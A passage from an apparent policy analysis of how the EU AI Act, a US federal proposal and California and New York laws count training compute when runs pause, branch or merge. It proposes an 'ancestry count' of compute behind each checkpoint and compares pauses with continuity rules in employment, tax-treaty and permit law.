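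A broad definition of a model that includes resumed training can also work in a developer's favour, because a law may treat older models more leniently. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extra time to the model's whole lifecycle. A developer that released a checkpoint in June 2025, paused training and resumed it in 2026 could argue that the result is still the old model and that the later deadline applies. If each run were counted separately, the later deadline would not apply.

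### Whether the European rules have changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems. The amendments do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The amended text keeps the threshold at 10^25.

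The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI are dated 18 July 2025, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the subject to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The later dates are most likely mistakes, because the contents Mayer Brown describes, including the 10^23 criterion and the exemptions for open-source models, match the 2025 document, and it identifies no change that would point to a revised edition. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when practical experience, court rulings or market developments make it necessary, but it has set no date.

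Pressure to revise the threshold itself has grown. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. In September, Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel also called for a review in an interview on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*. He expects hundreds of models to pass 10^25 within a few years and thinks the EU has to re-examine a standard it chose about three years ago.

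A higher threshold would create a separate problem for paused runs. If the Commission raised the figure to 10^26 during the five-month stop, the example run would resume under a threshold it would not reach. The developer could reasonably argue that the new figure applies, because the model had not met the old one when the law changed. But any notice already filed would be out of date, and the developer would again have no set way to withdraw it.

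For now the existing figure has consequences. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, request access to a model for evaluation and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent information requests to about 30 AI companies, according to 聯合新聞網.

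### The federal proposal's unit was the run

The United States nearly adopted a reporting rule that used the training run as its unit. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The order's interim threshold applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then drafted a permanent rule, published in September in the Federal Register (2024), that changed the unit from the model to the training run. Companies would have had to report if they were conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations".

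The proposal in the Federal Register defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". It added that training includes techniques from both pre-training and fine-tuning. The definition establishes which activities count as training, but not where one run stops and the next begins. It has no rule for a restart from a checkpoint and no instruction to add anything together.

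A regulator could have argued for one run in the example. Under the definition, "training" and "training run" mean the same thing, and one process of learning can include a pause. The bureau also wanted to know which companies were developing powerful models, and a developer that splits the work in two is still developing a powerful model. The developer could have answered that "any process" covers each segment separately, and that the threshold applies to "any" run by itself. At the extreme, this argument would make every restart after a hardware failure a new run, which nobody can have intended. But rejecting that extreme still leaves it unclear how a company should count training that stops for five months, or reinforcement learning that begins two months after pre-training ends.

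The reporting dates add to the uncertainty. Notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each covered plans for the following six months. Suppose training in the example starts on 1 March, stops on 10 April, resumes on 11 September and ends on 3 October.

If the developer intended from the start to reach 1.1×10^26, it would have reported the run on 15 January. By 15 July the chips have been idle for three months. A developer that expects to resume in September has a planned activity to report, provided the two segments form one run. A developer with no restart date has no planned activity to report within the six-month window, and the proposal gives no guidance on whether a developer with a stored checkpoint is still "conducting" a run. It might report that it has no relevant activity, and it would have to repeat that report for seven quarters before its filings could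 end.

Now suppose the developer planned to finish at 7×10^25 and decided in early August to continue. The next notice is due on 15 October, twelve days after training ends. Even if the rule counted the segments as one run, the government would learn of it too late to ask about it during training. Under the European deadline of two weeks, the developer would have to give notice in August. If the rule counted the segments as two runs, the developer would never have to report either.

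The department never issued a final version of the proposal, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for it, on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, which gave the bureau the power to demand information. The bureau had already used that power for a mandatory survey of AI companies in January 2024, before it proposed any rule. A future administration could also use the Act to require reporting, but it would have to decide again what counts as a run.

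### California and New York regulate the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model suited to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes "the original training run" and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

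This wording handles the example better than the federal proposal did, because nobody needs to decide when the run ended. If the second segment continues the original run, its compute counts. It also counts if the stop ended the original run, because the second segment then looks like a material modification of an existing model, adding more than half as much compute as the original run used. The total is 1.1×10^26 in both cases.

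To escape the rule, the developer would have to show that the checkpoint was not yet a foundation model when training stopped. That seems implausible after 7×10^25 operations on broad data, but it might be arguable for a run that stopped after a few days. The word "material" could also lead to arguments over whether each update in a long series of small ones counts. The words "the developer applies" could be disputed when a different company resumes the training.

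The duties apply to a "frontier developer", a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Because intent is enough, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of training. In the example, a developer that intended to reach 1.1×10^26 is a frontier developer from the start and remains one during the stop as long as it still intends to finish. A developer that planned only 7×10^25 becomes one when it decides to continue, because it has already begun training and now has the required intent.

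The law is less clear about abandoned runs. If a company plans a run of 1.1×10^26 operations, stops at 7×10^25 and drops the plan, then on a natural reading it ceases to be a frontier developer, because it has not used enough compute and no longer intends to. But the law has no procedure for declaring a run abandoned and no period after which an intention lapses, so it is unclear whether a company that says it "may return to the model" still qualifies. This matters most for a developer approaching the threshold for the first time, since a company that has already trained another model above 10^26 qualifies through that model anyway.

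Few duties under SB 53 depend on the progress of training, so a pause has less practical effect. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It does not have to notify the state before a run starts or when one stops. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default.

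The paused checkpoint would probably not appear in those summaries. With 7×10^25 operations, it is not yet a frontier model, even if the company uses it every day for its own research. It becomes one on about the eighteenth day after the restart, and the duty covers internal use from then on. If the company never deploys the resulting model, it does not have to publish a transparency report on it.

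New York's legislature took a similar position in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, but it identified large developers partly by their spending. A company qualified if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. This test would have made the developer the unit of counting, since it added up costs across models as well as across segments. A pause could not have reset the total, though money spent on a run that stopped short of the frontier-model threshold might not have counted toward it.

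Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's definitions. Like California's law, it counts the original training together with the developer's later modifications. It also replaces the spending test with a revenue test of $500 million. The example would therefore have much the same result as in California, and the same uncertainty remains about a developer that has stopped training and has not decided whether to continue.

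### Comparison of the rules

| Instrument and status | Unit of counting | Trigger | Later training | Pauses and abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force, read with the Commission's non-binding guidelines | The model, from the start of the large pre-training run | More than 10^25 FLOP; notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it | Counts if the same provider continues the model; compute behind reused parameters also counts | No reset after a pause; no duty to report a stop, no procedure for withdrawing a notice and no test of abandonment |
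| US Commerce Department proposal of 2024, never in force | The training run | More than 10^26 operations in a run under way or planned within six months; quarterly notice | Fine-tuning is training, but the text has no rule for adding it to earlier training | Silent on when a run ends, when two runs are one and what a pause does |
| California SB 53, in force | The model for compute; the developer for duties | More than 10^26 operations, used or intended; main report due at deployment | Counts if it is fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or another material modification by the developer | No reset after a pause; status may lapse when the developer gives up its intention, but the text has no test for this |
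| New York RAISE Act as amended, in force from 1 January 2027 | Largely as in California | More than 10^26 operations | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |

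## Counting compute through the chain of saved checkpoints

The European and Californian rules both add the compute from later training to the compute from earlier training, but neither fully explains how to count the compute when training splits into branches, goes back to an earlier point or combines several models. One way is to give each saved checkpoint an ancestry count, which is the compute of all the training that led to it, with nothing counted twice.

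### The formula

The training history can be drawn as a diagram. Each checkpoint is a point, and each segment of training is an arrow from the checkpoint where it started to the one where it ended. Training from scratch begins at a point with random parameters and a count of zero. To find the count for a checkpoint, follow the arrows backwards to the beginning and add up every segment on the way:

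A(c) = Σ C(s), for all segments s in S(c)

A(c) is the ancestry count of checkpoint c, S(c) is the set of segments that lead to it, directly or through other checkpoints, and C(s) is the compute of one segment. With the hardware formula for each segment, this becomes:

A(c) = Σ N · L · H · U

The length of a pause doesn't affect the count, because time between segments adds nothing to the sum. The final checkpoint in the five-month example has a count of 1.1×10^26, and a gap of five minutes or five years would give the same count. The reason for the stop doesn't matter either. Hundreds of hardware failures would split the sum into hundreds of smaller terms without changing the total.

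For a forecast, the developer adds the expected compute of the next segment to the count of the checkpoint it will start from.

### Branches and merges

Suppose a developer uses 6×10^25 operations to train a model and saves a checkpoint. The developer then continues training from that checkpoint twice, once with 5×10^25 operations to make model A and once with 2×10^25 to make model B. Finally, the developer merges the two models by averaging their parameters, which takes negligible compute.

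| Checkpoint | Segments that led to it | Ancestry count | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the shared trunk | Trunk | 6×10^25 | No |
| Model A | Trunk, first branch | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |
| Model B | Trunk, second branch | 8×10^25 | No |
| Merge of A and B | Trunk, both branches | 1.3×10^26 | Yes |

Adding the counts of A and B would give 1.9×10^26 for the merged model, which is more than the developer performed in the whole project, because the sum counts their shared trunk twice. Subtracting the trunk once gives the correct count: 1.1×10^26 + 8×10^25 − 6×10^25 = 1.3×10^26.

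To make this correction, the developer has to know which segments the two models share, and their totals aren't enough to work this out. For example, if two checkpoints have counts of 1.1×10^26 and 8×10^25, the merged model's count is 1.1×10^26 if one descends from the other and 1.9×10^26 if they have no training in common. Partial overlap gives a count in between. The developer therefore needs to keep a list of the segments that produced each checkpoint, as well as a running total.

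The project total is also 1.3×10^26, but it matches the merged model's count only because the merge included every segment. Without the merge, no model would have received that much training. The difference is larger in real projects. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI describe the final training run as the last step of a long process in which companies run experiments, generate data and train models they never release. A project total reasonably measures the size of a developer's operations, but using a threshold to find capable models requires a figure for each model.

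### Training that a rollback discards

The ancestry count includes only the steps that produced the final model's parameters, so it leaves out any segment discarded in a rollback. The K2-Horizon team, for instance, had to repeat about 3,500 steps after one rollback. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give such restarts as an example of how hard training compute is to define, and ask whether the extra compute should be "counted twice".

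The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends excluding discarded versions and branches, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, excludes them too. It compares discarded branches to earlier research, which helps the whole field and does not belong to any one model.

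The comparison slightly favors developers, because a failed branch can show the team which data or learning rate to avoid on that model, and the second attempt may be better as a result. This hardly matters for ordinary rollbacks. Even K2-Horizon's longest rollback was about 1% of its pre-training, far below the European Commission's 30% error margin.

It matters more when a developer discards a long branch. If the developer in the example drops model A and releases model B, model B's count is 8×10^25. But model A's checkpoint still has a count of 1.1×10^26, and the count for any training that starts from it will include that figure. Nobody has to decide whether the branch has been discarded for good, which is an advantage over a rule that exempts discarded training.

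A developer that measures the surviving segments by multiplying chip-hours by speed will include the discarded work unless it subtracts it. Erben and colleagues suggest using this hardware-based figure as an upper limit when checking the figure calculated from parameters and tokens. However, in the 23 pairs of estimates they compared, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Most rollbacks would be too small to detect within a gap of that size, so the developer needs training logs to show what it left out.

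### Merged and enlarged models

When developers train copies of a shared base model on different data and then merge them, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base's compute once and adding the compute unique to each copy, which gives the ancestry count. If a developer averages several checkpoints from one unbranched run, as the K2 Team did, the averaged model has the same count as the latest checkpoint in the average.

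This probably overstates what a merge achieves. Erben and colleagues note that merging usually brings diminishing returns, so the merged model, counted at 1.3×10^26 operations, may be barely better than model A at 1.1×10^26. The alternative is to estimate how much each branch contributed, which would require research rather than simple addition.

A developer can also start a larger model from a smaller one. If it trains a small model with 3×10^25 operations, duplicates some layers and trains the larger version with another 8×10^25, the ancestry count is 1.1×10^26.

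Erben and colleagues count compute differently when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token, from several trained models. In their example, a developer combines ten models trained with 10^25 operations each. They would count only the largest model's compute, giving 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, because they argue that the combination reuses existing abilities and does not necessarily create new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining a large model with many slightly smaller ones, and say regulators may need to reconsider if that happens.

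Their two rules can give different results for the same parameters. Suppose the trunk of 6×10^25 has two branches of 3×10^25 each. Averaging the two resulting models gives a count of 1.2×10^26, while using them as two experts in a larger model gives 9×10^25 before any further training. Only the first count exceeds a threshold of 10^26, although both models contain the results of the same training. The ancestry count is 1.2×10^26 in both cases.

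Partial reuse is harder to count. A developer might copy only an old model's embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, and start everything else at random. A strict ancestry count would add all of the old model's compute to the new model's total, which seems too much. A rule could count the old compute only if the new model reuses a minimum share of parameters, but any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, because a small group of parameters can matter more than a large one.

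### Distillation

The method's largest gap is that it misses distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. The student starts from random parameters rather than the teacher's, so its ancestry count excludes the teacher's compute. If the teacher took 1.1×10^26 operations and the student's own training takes 2×10^25, the student's ancestry count is 2×10^25, even though it may acquire much of the teacher's ability.

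A law can narrow the gap by also counting the operations the teacher performs to produce its outputs, which can be substantial. Suppose both models are dense and the teacher has five times as many parameters as the student. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes about six, so the teacher performs about 10 operations for every 6 used to train the student. If training the student took 2×10^25 operations, the law would add about 3.3×10^25 for the teacher, for a total of about 5.3×10^25. Counting these operations is easier to justify than counting the teacher's own training, because they are performed for the student.

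Erben and colleagues would count these operations when the teacher supplies probabilities for the student to match, but not when it writes text that other models could also learn from. They recognise, however, that the AI Act's recital on cumulative compute lists synthetic data generation. In either case, the operations are not a segment of training, so a rule has to add them to the ancestry count separately.

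### What the European guidelines settle

The European Commission's list of what counts towards the 10^25 threshold matches the ancestry count in most cases but leaves some cases open.

| Case | Ancestry count | European guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer stops and restarts | Adds both segments | Both count |
| Rollback | Leaves out the discarded segment | Unclear |
| Merged models | Adds every segment once | Training of all merged parameters counts; no express rule on a shared trunk |
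| Larger model started from a smaller one | Adds the smaller model's compute | Counts; no minimum share of reused parameters |
| Distillation | Leaves out the teacher's training | Teacher's training excluded; generating private training data counts |
| Two branches released separately | Gives each branch its own count | Unclear |

The last row could determine whether a developer has any duties. At a tenth of the scale, the example with two equal branches has a trunk of 6×10^24 operations and two branches of 3×10^24 each. Each finished model then has 9×10^24 operations behind it, just below the European threshold, while the whole project used 1.2×10^25. The guidelines treat all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, which suggests that the two branches are one model. If so, that model's training compute could be the full 1.2×10^25, and both releases would be presumed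 to pose systemic risk.

But the guidelines also tell providers to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and training one branch did not contribute to the other's. On that reading, neither release exceeds the threshold. This reading is better for finding capable models, because no single model was trained with 1.2×10^25 operations. The Frontier Model Forum treats such variants as having separate totals. If several exceed a threshold, it proposes that the developer report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months.

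Distillation has a similar problem. The guidelines' broad notion of a model appears to cover distillation, yet they exclude the parent model's training from the compute total "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A provider that distils its own checkpoint into a new network might therefore have one model for documentation without having to count the checkpoint's training compute.

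### Other tests of whether two segments belong together

A law that keeps "training run" as its unit must specify when two segments belong to the same run. The test could be based on the length of the gap between them, the developer's plan, the intended product or the amount of change between the segments.

A time limit is the easiest to apply, because chip logs record when training stopped and started. With a 90-day limit, for instance, hardware failures and most waits for a free cluster would not end a run, but the five-month pause would, even if training resumed from the last checkpoint with nothing changed. A rule based only on time would also count two unrelated models as one run if a developer trained them from scratch one after the other. Other laws that use time limits for continuing activities usually combine them with a second condition.

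If the test is whether segments belong to one plan or budget, segments separated by a long pause count as one run when the developer intended the pause from the start. Pre-training and reinforcement learning also count as one run if the company had already scheduled the reinforcement learning. But if the company planned to finish at 7×10^25 operations and decided four months later to continue, the segments count as separate runs, even though the final model is the same as if the company had planned to continue. A budget can also be too broad, since it may pay for several unrelated models and all the experiments behind them.

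A test based on the intended product would count the five versions of K2-Horizon as one training run, because the team trained them in parallel and then merged them for one release. The test works poorly for a general-purpose base model that the developer later turns into several products, and for a model that the developer uses only internally. The developer may not have chosen a product when training stops, and it can change a model's name or release plan without changing the parameters.

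One possible test would count a new run after any material change in the training. This would identify restarts in which the developer is doing something substantially different, but it would also separate pre-training from fine-tuning, and K2-Horizon's first phase from its second, even though the later training depends on the earlier in both cases. California instead adds the compute used for a material modification to the compute already used.

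The ancestry count avoids these problems because it depends on whether the later segment inherits parameters. However, it does not show when a duty to report begins or ends, because the compute behind a checkpoint stays the same whatever the developer intends. Plans and time limits are more useful for that purpose, since they concern what the developer is doing now.

### The case for counting only pre-training

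In 2024, Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for leaving fine-tuning and other post-training out of the compute count. The scaling laws that justify a threshold describe how performance depends on pre-training compute, so they do not support adding post-training compute to the total. Post-training also used little compute, at most about 14% as much as pre-training in the cases they knew of, except for one small robotics model. Developers, often at different companies, fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring every version again would be a heavy burden. Instead, Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to account for post-training when testing a model's abilities.

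The burden is smaller when the same developer does all the training, because it only has to add each new segment to a stored total. The second reason has weakened as post-training has grown. For its R1 model, DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute on post-training, according to a 2025 study by Erben and colleagues. Heim co-wrote that study, which counts all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, including post-training.

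The argument about scaling laws is still strong. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that when pre-training scale drove progress, regulators could identify the leading companies by their use of chips and energy and roughly predict what the next model could do. But Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that a raw sum of pre-training and post-training compute may become a steadily worse guide to capability, because an operation in post-training may add more capability than one in pre-training.

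This objection also applies to the ancestry count, which gives every operation the same weight. But excluding post-training makes the problem worse, because it gives the more productive operations no weight. Weighting pre-training and post-training differently would require a reliable conversion rate between them, which would change with each new method.

If the regulator counted only pre-training, it would still need a rule for adding segments separated by a pause, because both segments in the five-month example could be pre-training. It would also need to decide where pre-training ends, which is difficult for a model with two long phases, like K2-Horizon.

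### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of this by attaching duties to large AI companies. One trigger they suggest is a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing. A company above that threshold would have the same duties whether its latest run was active, paused or abandoned.

They argue that states may answer questions about what to count differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another. Developers would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training practices to catch them. They also describe a company that uses a regulated model to discover a better architecture and then trains a new model with less compute. The new model inherits no parameters, so its ancestry count starts from zero. They raise another difficulty with models that keep learning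 after release. Each update would add a segment, and training may become hard to separate from ordinary use.

The main objection to a spending limit is that it can miss a capable model from a company that spends relatively little. A spending limit also needs its own rules about time. At the rental price of $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed for Nvidia's H100 chip, the two segments in the five-month example would cost about $89 million and $50 million. If the pause ran over the new year, the developer would stay below an annual limit of $100 million in both years despite spending almost $140 million on one model. This could help a smaller developer training its first model near the threshold, but not the largest companies, which exceed such a limit through their other work.

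Some duties also require the regulator to know which model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could include requirements for particular models once it covers a company. The law could then use the ancestry count to select those models and the company's size to determine its general duties.

### Limits on the whole graph of computation

Some proposals go further than the ancestry count and would limit the total computation in a model's causal history. That total would include the computation used to train every model that supplied its parameters or some of its training data, the models behind those, and so on. Inspectors would supervise training above one limit, and training above a higher limit would be forbidden by default. This would close the gap for distillation, because a student's total would include the teacher's full 1.1×10^26 operations as well as its own 2×10^25.

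The total would soon be very large for almost every model, because text on the internet now includes the output of many AI systems. A developer that trains on this text would have to trace which models wrote what. Erben and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model produced it. The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data for a similar reason. A proposal can exempt data that provably existed before a certain date, but this helps less as time passes.

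The size of the contribution would not matter either, so a university group that trained a small model on a thousand answers from a leading system would have to count all the compute behind that system. Counting only the compute behind inherited parameters misses some of what a model learns from other models, but a developer that did all the training itself can calculate the total from its own records.

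## How other laws treat a gap in a continuing activity

The ancestry count shows which operations to add, but a developer's duties also depend partly on time, so lawmakers have to decide how a pause affects those duties. They have already faced this question with seasonal jobs, building sites and half-built power plants. Their rules treat a gap in one of three ways: they count it as part of the activity, leave it out and join the periods on either side, or treat it as a break in continuity and restart the count.

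These effects give very different results for the five-month example. With the dates used earlier for the federal proposal, the developer trains from 1 March to 10 April and from 11 September to 3 October, a total of 64 days of training with a gap of 153 days.

### Continuous employment in Britain

In Great Britain, rights such as redundancy pay depend on how long an employee has worked for the same employer without a break. Sections 210 to 219 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* set out how to measure this period week by week. A week counts if a contract of employment covers any part of it, and a week that does not count normally breaks continuity. *Continuous employment and employee rights*, official guidance from Northern Ireland, explains that the weeks before the most recent break no longer count.

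The Act makes exceptions for several kinds of absence:

| Week away from work | Does it count? | Does it break continuity? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary cessation of work | Yes | No |
| Sickness or injury, with no contract in place | Yes, up to 26 weeks | Only after 26 weeks |
| Absence during which, by arrangement or custom, the job continues | Yes | No |
| Strike | No | No |
| Any other week without a contract | No | Yes |

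For a strike, the tribunal makes the employee's start date later by the number of days lost. If a law treated the five-month pause this way, the start of the run would move from 1 March to 1 August, and on 3 October the run would be 64 days old.

Under section 210(5), a tribunal presumes that employment was continuous unless someone proves otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). In practice the burden of proof falls on the employer, which is likely to have better records.

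The Act does not define "temporary". The House of Lords interpreted the word in *Ford v Warwickshire County Council* (1983), which concerned a teacher who worked under a new contract every academic year and had none in the summer. Lord Diplock said a tribunal should look back from the end of the last contract and decide whether the gap was short relative to the combined length of the contracts on either side, which he considered a question of fact and degree. The teacher's summer gaps were short enough to count as temporary.

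Longer gaps have been harder to judge. In *Nestle UK Ltd v. Johnson* (2002), a seasonal packer at a sweet factory had a gap of 147 days between contracts of 138 and 223 days. A lower tribunal found her employment continuous because the gap fitted the seasonal pattern. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the lower tribunal had asked the wrong question and sent the case back for a new hearing, adding that the answer was not just a matter of arithmetic. Its judgment also reviews two earlier cases. In *Flack v Kodak*, Lord Justice Woolf warned that for irregular work a tribunal should consider the whole history of the employment, because looking only at the periods of work on either side of a gap could be misleading. In *Sillars v Charrington Fuels*, the Court of Appeal refused to treat a fuel driver's gaps as temporary. In one year he had worked for 30 weeks and been off for 21½.

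The gap in the five-month example is about as long as the driver's, but the training lasted only nine weeks in total. The gap is 2.4 times as long as the two training segments combined, so it could hardly count as relatively short. It would break continuity, and only the 23 days after the restart would count. The developer could still argue that an arrangement or custom preserved continuity, for instance if it had kept the training team assigned to the model throughout, but near a threshold it would have no reason to.

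Whether a gap counts as a temporary cessation does not depend on what the parties expected at the time. Employment Cases Update's *Hussain v Acorn Independent College Ltd* (2010) reports the case of a teacher hired by a college to cover for a sick colleague until the summer. The colleague then resigned, and the college gave the teacher a permanent post from September. An employment judge held that the summer gap broke continuity because the teacher had not expected further work. The appeal judge reversed this because expectations are not part of the Act's test and both sides accepted that seven weeks out of 59 was short. On the same reasoning, whether the developer planned the second segment from the outset or decided on it in the fourth month would make no difference.

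This avoids arguments about intention, but it works only in hindsight. If training continued for 300 days after the restart instead of 23, the gap would be 45% of the training time, and a tribunal might well call it temporary. So nobody could know on 11 September whether the restart continued the old run or began a new one. A tribunal can work this way because it decides after the employment has ended, but a regulator that wants notice before a model crosses a threshold cannot wait that long.

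### Building sites in tax treaties

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, which usually means a fixed place of business such as an office or factory. Building sites are harder to classify because they are temporary. The model treaty of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, solves this by counting a building site as a permanent establishment only if it "lasts more than twelve months" (quoted in Martín Jiménez, *Problems of Interpretation of Article 5(3) OECD Model*).

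A site's duration is the time elapsed from when the contractor starts work there, including preparatory work, until the contractor completes the job or permanently abandons it. Temporary interruptions, such as bad weather or labour shortages, count towards the twelve months. If a contractor builds for seven months, stops for three because of winter and finishes in another three, the site has lasted thirteen months and is taxable, although work went on for only ten. The model treaty has no rule on who must prove how long a site lasted, so that depends on national tax law.

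The OECD's twelve-month threshold has no special basis. vLex's *Chapter INTM264800*, a copy of a British tax manual, explains that the OECD, for the sake of clarity, took twelve months as a sufficient indication of a fixed place of business. The United Nations' *Revised Commentary on Article 5 of the UN Model* (2020) describes a six-month test in the UN's model treaty. Kluwer International Tax Blog's *Controversy over the qualification of a building site* (2022) notes that countries can agree on as little as three months in specific cases, and that neither organisation justifies its figure.

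If the developer had planned both segments from the start, the five-month example would have lasted 217 days, or about seven months. This is below the OECD limit but above the UN limit, so counting the pause would make the run taxable under the UN model, although the developer trained for only 64 days.

The developer's plan matters more here than in employment law. If it had planned to stop at 7×10^25 operations, it could argue that it completed the job on 10 April and that September's training was a new project. If it had planned 1.1×10^26, it had only interrupted the job. Treaties have separate rules against splitting one project into several short contracts, but these do not specify how long an interruption can last. Pijl argues for a "limited inclusion" of interruptions in *Interruptions in Building Site Permanent Establishments* (2013), so even the basic rule has been open to dispute.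 The OECD revised its commentary on Article 5 in November 2025, but the changes described in PwC Deutschland's *2025 Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025) concern people working from home.

### Construction permits for sources of air pollution

In the United States, a company needs a permit before it builds a major new source of air pollution in an area with relatively clean air. The federal rules are in 40 CFR 52.21 (eCFR, *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*), and several states have similarly worded rules. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Section 204.830 Permit Expiration*, for instance, makes the permit invalid if construction does not begin within 18 months, stops for 18 months or more, or does not finish within a reasonable time.

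These limits exist because a permit reflects the air quality, technology and regulations of its time. If it never lapsed, a company could hold it for years and then build an outdated plant. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Commence Construction*, an index of guidance letters, lists a 1979 letter about a power company that had neither begun continuous construction by June 1975 nor obtained a permit by March 1978. The question was whether the company had to go through the stricter review procedure in the revised 1978 regulations.

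A permit holder can ask for more time but must make a "satisfactory showing" that an extension is justified. *Guidance on Extension of Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) Permits* (Page, 2014) sets out the agency's view of what justifies one. According to a summary by NACAA, an association of air-pollution agencies, a first extension generally lasts another 18 months and does not require a new analysis of the permit's terms.

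When a project is approved in several phases, the gap between phases does not count towards the 18 months, provided the regulator approved that gap in advance. A company that has approval to build a second generating unit five years after the first therefore does not lose it in between. But it must begin each phase within 18 months of the "projected and approved commencement date" (wording from the parallel rule for Indian country in the eCFR).

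Under this rule, the five-month pause would have no effect, and the developer would not have to prove anything. If the developer had listed the second segment as a phase starting on 11 September, the 18 months would run from that date. If it did not decide to continue until the fourth month, there would be no approved phase, but the developer would still have more than a year left when it resumed.

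A permit's expiry also does not undo any construction. After 18 months the company loses its approval, but the foundations and half-finished buildings remain, and it can apply for a new permit to complete them. Similarly, a developer's notice to an AI regulator could expire after a long pause without changing the compute count.

### Tax credits for wind and solar power

In July 2025, Congress restricted two federal tax credits for clean electricity. Wind and solar facilities that enter service after 2027 can receive them only if construction began by 4 July 2026. This gave developers a reason to do token work before the deadline and leave the rest for later. To prevent this, the IRS's *Notice 2025-42* (2025) requires both physical work "of a significant nature" before the deadline and a continuous programme of construction afterwards.

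Here the US tax authority is concerned with whether construction kept going, not with how much time passed. Some stops do not count against the taxpayer if they were beyond its control. The IRS lists eleven such excusable disruptions, without claiming that the list is complete:

- severe weather and natural disasters
- delays in obtaining permits
- delays that a government requests in writing for reasons such as public safety
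- delays in connecting to the grid
- delays in making custom components
- labour stoppages
- inability to obtain scarce specialised equipment
- the presence of endangered species
- financing delays
- supply shortages

The original lists weather and natural disasters separately. Whether a disruption was excusable is decided in the year the facility enters service, so a developer that stops work cannot be sure how the IRS will treat the gap.

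Solar and wind developers can no longer count planning and purchasing as continuing activity when physical work pauses. According to Mondaq's *IRS Notice 2025-42*, earlier guidance accepted "continuous efforts", such as signing equipment contracts and obtaining permits, but the new rules require continuing physical work. Mondaq's *IRS Issues New Begin Construction Rules for Solar and Wind Projects* adds that energy storage, geothermal and nuclear projects stay under the older guidance. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) summarises a later notice on a separate condition for the credits, which concerns components and assistance from certain foreign entities.

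A safe harbour lets most projects avoid disputes about particular gaps. The IRS automatically treats construction as continuous if the facility enters service by the end of the fourth calendar year after the year construction began. For a project begun in June 2026, the deadline is 31 December 2030. Excusable disruptions do not extend the deadline, but a taxpayer who misses it can still try to show from the facts that construction was continuous.

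The five-month example would easily fit within this safe harbour, because training finishes in the year it began. Without the safe harbour, the result would depend on the reason for the pause. A shortage of chips resembles the supply shortages on the list, and the list also covers a delay that a government requests in writing for public safety. A developer that pauses for safety on its own initiative, or moves the chips to another model, would probably fail the test because the pause was its own choice. Testing the checkpoint or ordering more chips during the pause would not help, just as signing contracts no longer helps a wind farm.

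### What each effect does to the example

The three possible effects of the pause change the age of the run on 3 October and, in one case, the compute count:

| Effect of the pause | Where other laws use it | Age of the run | Compute counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts | Interruptions on building sites, temporary cessations of work | 217 days | 1.1×10^26 FLOP |
| The law leaves it out without breaking continuity | Strikes, gaps between approved construction phases | 64 days | 1.1×10^26 FLOP |
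| It breaks continuity | Other weeks without an employment contract, 18-month stops in construction | 23 days | 4×10^25 FLOP |

The top two rows give the same compute, so for a compute threshold it matters only whether the pause breaks continuity, not whether a law counts the pause or leaves it out.

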